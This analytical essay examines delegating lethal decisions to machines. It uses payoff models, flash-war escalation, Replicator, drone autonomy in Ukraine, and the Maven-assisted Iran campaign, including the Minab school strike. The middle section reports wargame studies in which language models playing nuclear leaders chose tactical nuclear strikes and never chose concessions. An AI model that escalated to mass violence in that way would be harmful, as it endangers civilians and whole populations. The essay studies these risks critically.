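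The history of poison gas illustrates the danger of an arms race, but it also shows that such a race is not inevitable. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain retaliated with gas that September. In the Second World War, both countries held large stocks of gas, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other, in good part because each expected retaliation.

Schmidt also sells autonomous drones. In July 2025 he signed an agreement with Ukraine's defence minister as chief executive of Swift Beat, an American drone maker. The company was to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year at cost price, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). Schmidt is the sole beneficiary of the Estonian company that owns Swift Beat, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine and Eric Schmidt's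 Swift Beat to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems*. The business is now called Perennial Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Perennial a three-year contract worth up to $500 million. The US Army had already bought 13,000 of the company's Merops interceptors at roughly $15,000 each, or about $195 million in all, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone systems*. Merops shoots down attack drones, one of the least controversial uses of an autonomous weapon. The contract also covers a strike drone called Hornet. Gardels told readers about Schmidt's drone ventures when introducing the interview.

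### When delegation stops paying

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to keep people approving attacks or let machines decide. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by delegating whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a reasonable model of what worries Schmidt.

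The picture leaves out inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in a way no leader intended. Let *p* be the chance that two delegated forces set off runaway escalation, and *L* the loss to each country if they do. Mutual delegation is then worth 2 − *pL*. If that is less than 1, which is what A gets by holding back against a rival that delegates, A does better to hold back. With *L* at 20, this happens once *p* exceeds 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent mutual delegation is worth 0.

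This does not make both sides hold back. With mutual delegation at 0, A still prefers to delegate if it expects B to show restraint, because delegating gives it 4 and restraint gives it 3. The game has become chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each country gains by convincing the other that it has already committed to delegating. A government might try to make its rival back off by announcing that its weapons will return fire automatically, but if both governments do this, each gets 0.

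There are signs that people would use automation to strengthen their threats. In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control.

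Restraint could be easier to sustain if the two countries face this choice repeatedly. Under the original payoffs, a country that breaks mutual restraint gains 1 once, then loses 1 in every later round because its rival stops holding back too. If both care enough about the future, each does better by continuing to hold back. But each must be able to notice when the other has cheated, so the verification problem remains.

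So Schmidt's conclusion holds if *pL* is small and fails if it is large. The table also understates the danger of delegation, because it puts all the danger in the cell where both sides delegate, and one side's automation can kill people even if the other side doesn't delegate.

### How likely is runaway escalation?

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew, which had poor contact with other units and about a minute to decide, approved the shot. Ten days later the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had meant only to make the launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

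A person approved the first of these shots, so human approval is not much protection when the person has a minute to decide and only the machine's label to go on. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very rare error will happen. The batteries also engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles they were there to stop. Neither accident caused escalation, because the victims were on the same side as the batteries that shot them down, but the same error against a Russian aircraft could cause escalation.

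Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, is the writer most associated with the idea of a "flash war". He takes it from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones down by almost 1,000 points before it recovered most of the loss within minutes. No trader wanted this, but each program reacted to price changes caused by the others, and its reaction changed prices again.

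Weapons could do something similar. Suppose, again for illustration, that two systems each answer incoming fire in two seconds, with 50% more force than they received. The tenth reply would come after 20 seconds and be about 58 times as forceful as the opening fire. If people took five minutes over each reply, the same ten replies would take 50 minutes, which would leave time for someone to try to stop the escalation by telephone.

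Markets also have exchanges that can halt trading. On the day of the crash, the Chicago exchange halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Scharre's main point is that no one can halt both sides when two countries are at war. But missiles take time to reach their targets and launchers run out of ammunition, so a physical battle cannot escalate as quickly as a price can fall. The analogy fits cyber operations best and is rather poor for drones that cross a front at 100 km/h. Nobody has yet seen a flash war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes the literature for dwelling on such risks and neglecting the bargaining advantages that AI might bring.

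The RAND wargame comes closest to a direct test. Players ran a conventional crisis with AI and autonomous forces, and the speed of those forces led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. But this was a single exploratory game, which shows that people playing commanders find the mechanism believable but doesn't show how often it would operate.

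Language models let researchers run many more games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

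In Payne's most striking result, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the game ended, so the model was facing final defeat rather than a shortage of seconds to think, and the result does not prove that time pressure makes machines reckless. Payne also built in random accidents that made some moves more violent than the player had chosen. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated a lesser, though still extreme, choice.

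Other researchers found much less nuclear escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and chose actual use in under 2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games included many decisions, about 31 on average, counting both players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. That is still only half of what Payne found, so something else about the games must explain the rest.

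In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), both analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the goal the AI is given. They ran a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states played by AI. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could invent moves instead of picking from a menu as in Payne's design, so they do not claim to know which difference from his design mattered. If the goal is the cause, that is a problem for delegation, because a commander who delegates a battle has to give the machine an objective.

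The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. They had no human answers for comparison, so nobody can say whether generals would be more consistent. These tests also covered advice and strategy from general-purpose language models, not the software that steers an interceptor.

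None of this gives a value for *p*. An advocate of delegation can believe it is half a per cent and a critic can believe it is 20 per cent, and the evidence rules out neither estimate. Who is fighting matters a good deal, because when the possible loss is larger, a smaller chance of disaster is enough to make delegation a bad bet. Between nuclear powers, the loss could be nearly everything.

### Why nuclear launch is the exception

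Schmidt drops the argument from speed when it comes to nuclear weapons. He told Gardels that the case for AI-driven speed is weakest there. He fears a machine that works as designed but acts on bad data faster than anyone can stop it.

His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre outside Moscow on 26 September 1983. Just after midnight a siren sounded and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen, according to a World Economic Forum (2018) article. The system went on to report five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds, and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Schmidt goes too far when he says that passing on the alert would "almost certainly" have triggered a retaliatory launch, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide,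 and their ground radars would have shown nothing. Petrov doubted the alert and had a few minutes to act on that doubt. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a person in the loop, but they had less time and trusted the screen more.

The payoffs are also different for nuclear launch. A country with missile submarines at sea can absorb an attack and retaliate hours later, so it gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch in seconds. In the table, the payoff for delegating against a restrained rival would fall below 4. If it is below 3, neither side has a reason to abandon mutual restraint, and each gives up little by keeping a promise to leave people in charge, even if nobody can verify that the promise is kept.

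That helps to explain why governments have been willing to make the promise. In 2021 the commission recommended that the United States state publicly that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, alongside the pledges it hoped for from Russia and China. Gardels recalls in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that Schmidt and Kissinger went to Beijing in 2023 to press for an agreement on AI in nuclear strike decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments then announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements were not a treaty and set up no inspections.

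Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some such commitment, by Jensen and colleagues' count. The exceptions are Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The pledges also do not cover every step before a launch. A president who keeps the final decision may still rely on an AI system's assessment of whether an attack is under way.

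The exception also depends on the submarines staying hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that whether AI is destabilising will ultimately depend on the ability to strike back after an attack. Schmidt worries that AI will get better at finding submarines and mobile launchers. If it does, a government warned of an attack will have to launch within minutes or risk losing its weapons, and delegating that decision to a machine will look attractive after all.

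## Replicator and the evidence from Ukraine and Iran

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in combat, "at a scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains", within 18 to 24 months. Her main reason for the programme was that China has more of nearly everything, although people often cite Replicator as the machine-speed argument turned into policy.

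### A programme built around numbers

Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass: "more ships, more missiles, more people". According to TWZ (2023), a defence news site, she promised to counter it with American mass that would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat". In a second speech nine days later, according to the U.S. Department of War, she imagined satellites "flung into space scores at a time", too many for an enemy to destroy.

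The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains the military reasoning for using many cheap systems. They spread out combat power, so an enemy cannot destroy much of it with one shot. They can also cost more to shoot down than to build. In a hypothetical case, if China fired a $1 million missile to destroy a $50,000 drone, it would spend twenty times what the United States lost.

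Hicks also wanted systems that would keep working under jamming, when bandwidth was "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied". According to The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense* (2023), she said the systems would empower American troops, "not overpower or undercut their abilities", and told an audience in September 2023 that a human is always responsible for the use of force, "full stop". With that statement she promised human responsibility, but not that a person would approve each attack.

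When Replicator's leaders talked about speed, they mostly meant the speed of procurement. Doug Beck ran the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology and that coordinated Replicator. In the unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), he described the programme as "first and foremost about transforming internal processes".

Large numbers of drones still create a need for autonomy because they require so many staff. Bondar and Mande counted three to six people per drone in Ukraine. At that ratio, flying 3,000 drones at once would take 9,000 to 18,000 people. If software let one operator direct twenty drones, 150 operators could direct all 3,000. But if all twenty of an operator's drones reached their targets within the same minute, the operator would have three seconds for each. A force that automates to save labour can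 therefore also run short of time, even against a slow enemy.

### What Replicator delivered

In June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman published an insiders' history, *Move Fast and Scale*. It puts the planned cost of the first phase at about $1 billion over two years. Congress publicly acknowledged more than $200 million for fiscal year 2024, but Hicks and Sherman say the real total was higher. The Pentagon asked for another $500 million for 2025, but Congress passed no regular defence budget that year.

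The Pentagon kept most of the systems it chose for Replicator secret, but the Congressional Research Service names four that officials confirmed. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600 are loitering munitions, which circle an area and then dive into a target. Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100 are small drones used mainly for reconnaissance. The department also hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control. The Congressional Research Service asked whether such systems could fly far enough to be useful in the Pacific. The Switchblade 600 has a range of about 40 km, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest.

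Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025, and the usual verdict is that only hundreds of systems had arrived. Petraeus and Flanagan repeat this figure in the essay discussed below. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to one former official. It matches what T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme's first phase, said in *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a Brookings panel discussion, but Allen was describing the position when he left, a couple of months before the deadline. Hundreds of drones had reached the troops by then, with thousands more on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line", and he counted that as success. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether the programme met its goal. Replicator was therefore well short of its goal in early summer, but nobody has published a reliable total for the end of August.

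Even Replicator's full goal of several thousand systems would have been small compared with drone production in the war in Ukraine, which inspired the program. Ukraine assembled about 3.5 million drones in 2025, or about 9,600 a day. Many were far simpler than a Switchblade, but the goal was still less than one day's output. Allen himself thought American ground forces needed about ten times what Replicator delivered.

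### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's first phase to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body under Special Operations Command. The group had received about $226 million. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it, about 240 times as much, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

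Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and build careers. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants it established by 1 October 2027 and has set up an interim team, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it.

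A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had already put an option for one into its draft defence bill in June. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the team's memo of 30 November, which states that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. He could probably start work that way, though he cannot delegate powers or money that Congress has not given him.

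The reasons given for the command are much closer to Hicks's than to the hyperwar argument. The memo defines the command's mission as building cheap unmanned forces at scale and "winning the cost exchange". Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Adapting faster means getting new software in two weeks instead of two years, which depends on contracts and engineers and requires no change in who approves an attack.

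### Petraeus and Flanagan's case for speed

In March 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published *The Autonomous Battlefield*, by David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and then ran the CIA, and Isaac Flanagan. The article makes the case for speed that Replicator's founders did not make. Its central prediction is that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

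Petraeus and Flanagan argue that attacks today are slow because staff officers work out the options, a commander deliberates and gives orders, subordinates pass the orders on, and pilots steer the machines. They expect armies to replace much of this process with autonomous formations, groups of air, ground and sea machines as large as a battalion that share information and coordinate with each other. Such a formation could exploit an opening before the enemy closed it. It could also keep attacking after jamming had cut every communications link in the sector, when a remotely piloted force would stall. They think an army that insisted on having humans set the pace would be at a serious disadvantage even if it had more drones.

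Petraeus and Flanagan want to keep commanders but have them do their work earlier and much more exactly. Before launch, a commander would have to specify the permitted targets, the area, the time limit, the prohibited actions, the conditions for aborting, and what the machines should do in unforeseen situations. People would still make the decisions about escalation and political purpose, and would monitor the mission and be able to call it off while communications lasted. The proposal adds practical detail to the commission's idea of judgment in advance.

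In their example, a commander lets the machines strike enemy armoured vehicles moving along a defined corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The rule works well in open country. The confirmation requirement applies in a circle of about 0.8 square kilometres around each building. A vehicle crossing straight through that circle at 40 km/h leaves it after 90 seconds, so a drone that cannot get an answer could wait for the vehicle to leave.

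In a town, the rule would bring back most of the approvals that autonomy was supposed to remove. If hospitals and schools stood on a grid 700 metres apart, every point in the town would be within 500 metres of one. A jammed drone also cannot request confirmation. If it finds a tank parked beside a school, it must either hold fire, which gives the enemy a safe place to park, or attack without the confirmation the commander required. Petraeus and Flanagan tell commanders to plan for lost communications but do not say which of these the drone should do. The rule is only followed if the drone holds fire, so an army that adopts it should expect to miss targets.

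Their main battlefield example only weakly supports the prediction. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in what was reportedly the first assault using only unmanned systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders while aerial drones provided surveillance and dropped bombs. The assault succeeded, Ukrainian infantry later took the ground, and the brigade lost none of its machines to jamming. But people controlled all the machines, with pilots in separate places watching shared video and timing their actions by hand.

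Petraeus and Flanagan present this as a step towards formations that will not need the pilots, and they may be right. But they also say that autonomy from launch exists only in "fledgling form", so the claim about waiting for approval is still a forecast. No army has yet lost a battle to an autonomous formation because its officers were too slow to give approval. Much of the delay they describe comes from staff work and relaying orders, which software could shorten while leaving one person to approve the result.

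### Why Ukrainian drones are becoming autonomous

Ukraine and Russia have both given drones more autonomy, mainly because of jamming. Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch systems expecting to lose the link within minutes. The link is usually weakest at the end of the flight, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and jamming is strongest near the target.

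The common remedy is terminal guidance. The operator finds and selects the target on the video feed, and software then steers the drone towards it for the last stretch. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the final 500 metres in 18 seconds. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop, because a person chose the target.

Autonomous navigation can greatly increase the success rate of attack drones. In a March 2025 CSIS report on Ukraine's use of AI, Bondar put the rate at 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones and 70 to 80 per cent for those with autonomous navigation. At the middle of each range, an army needs about seven manually flown drones per hit, or between one and two with the software. Bondar's figures come from practitioners, not a controlled trial, and the software may have gone first to better drones or crews. In February 2025, Jack Watling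 and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent reached them. Even from 40 per cent, a rise to 75 per cent would nearly halve the number of drones needed.

An improvement of that size is a strong reason to adopt the software. But the drone hits more often because it no longer needs the radio in the last few seconds of flight, not because anyone decides faster.

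Fibre-optic drones support this reading. Since 2024 both armies have used large numbers of drones that trail a thin glass cable back to the operator. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Armies accept these drawbacks to keep a person in control until impact. That choice would be hard to explain if they wanted autonomy chiefly because human operators are too slow.

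Drones that can find and strike a target without an operator's continuous control are still rare. Petraeus and Flanagan count them in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled systems. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, they would make up less than 0.3 per cent of a fleet the size of Ukraine's 2025 production. A larger share must be able to finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, since terminal guidance is simpler and cheaper, but those drones provide little evidence about machines choosing targets.

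The war in Ukraine could still move towards faster decisions. Once a drone can recognise a tank well enough to follow it, letting it pick the tank mostly requires new software and a new order from the commander. A unit that adopts autonomy to beat jamming therefore acquires most of what it would need for machine-speed attack, and if the enemy took that step first, Schmidt's "asymmetry of restraint" would put pressure on the unit to follow. This is a reason to take Petraeus and Flanagan's forecast seriously. So far, though, the speed that has plainly mattered in Ukraine is the speed of adaptation. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine.

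### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *Newsweek*'s "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) reports that the Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven began as a project that Robert Work set up in April 2017 to make software pick out objects in drone video. The current version, built by the software company Palantir, combines imagery with other intelligence, suggests targets and helps match them to weapons.

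Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because people still approve the strikes. The campaign is therefore some evidence against the claim that a force with a person in every decision must lose, since American forces kept human approval and still attacked at a rate of one target every 86 seconds. Software did the searching and sorting, which used to take most of the time. This evidence is limited because Iran was much weaker in the air and could do little to exploit any American delay. A war against China would be a harder test. Air forces also usually choose many of their first targets before a war starts, so the rate does not show that people found and approved 1,000 new targets in one day.

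The average doesn't show how carefully people checked each target, because many reviewers can work at once. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. If 20 people split 1,000 targets between them and spent an eight-hour shift doing nothing but review, each target would get just under ten minutes. With 200 people, each would get more than an hour and a half. A country that can spend $54 billion on drones can afford enough people to review targets carefully at this tempo, but an army that uses the software to cut its staff by 99 per cent will not have them.

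Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that one targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That reduces the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. An officer can check in 45 seconds that the entry on the screen is complete and consistent, but would need longer to find out whether it is true.

More targets also mean more mistakes, even if the software and the reviewers are as good as before. If 1 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half the errors, five bad strikes go ahead. With 3,000 targets, fifteen would. Reviewers who rely on the same outdated file as the software may catch none of the errors.

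### The Minab school strike

One strike in the campaign killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Newsweek* describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so these explanations rest on what officials told journalists, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

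Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in September 2026. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement is compatible with the officials' account, since software can work as designed and still pass on an old error. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, *The Next Web* reported.

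Minab is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because no autonomous weapon is known to have been involved. It is better evidence about human approval, the safeguard that many critics want to keep. People approved strikes in the campaign, and the school was still hit, much as the Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado. An advocate of autonomy could reasonably ask how much protection the approval provided.

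The Patriot crew was short of time, but a school building stays where it is. If the information was out of date, someone could have ordered a new image or asked an analyst who knew the town, and the delay would probably have done little harm. If officials did ignore warnings, somebody had already found the problem, and the organisation failed in how it treated the person who raised it. Neither failure is a reason to remove the human check, because a weapon that chose its own targets from the same outdated file would have made the same error, perhaps with no one to raise a warning.

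The strike also exposes a gap in the limits that Petraeus and Flanagan propose. If a database lists a school as a military building, the 500-metre rule for schools does not apply to it, and the machine attacks with every condition apparently satisfied. Commanders who set limits in advance therefore depend on current, accurate maps even more than those who approve each strike, because they have given up the last chance to check the target. The Pentagon could make the lesson of Minab much clearer by publishing how long the reviewers spent on that target and the date of the newest image they had.
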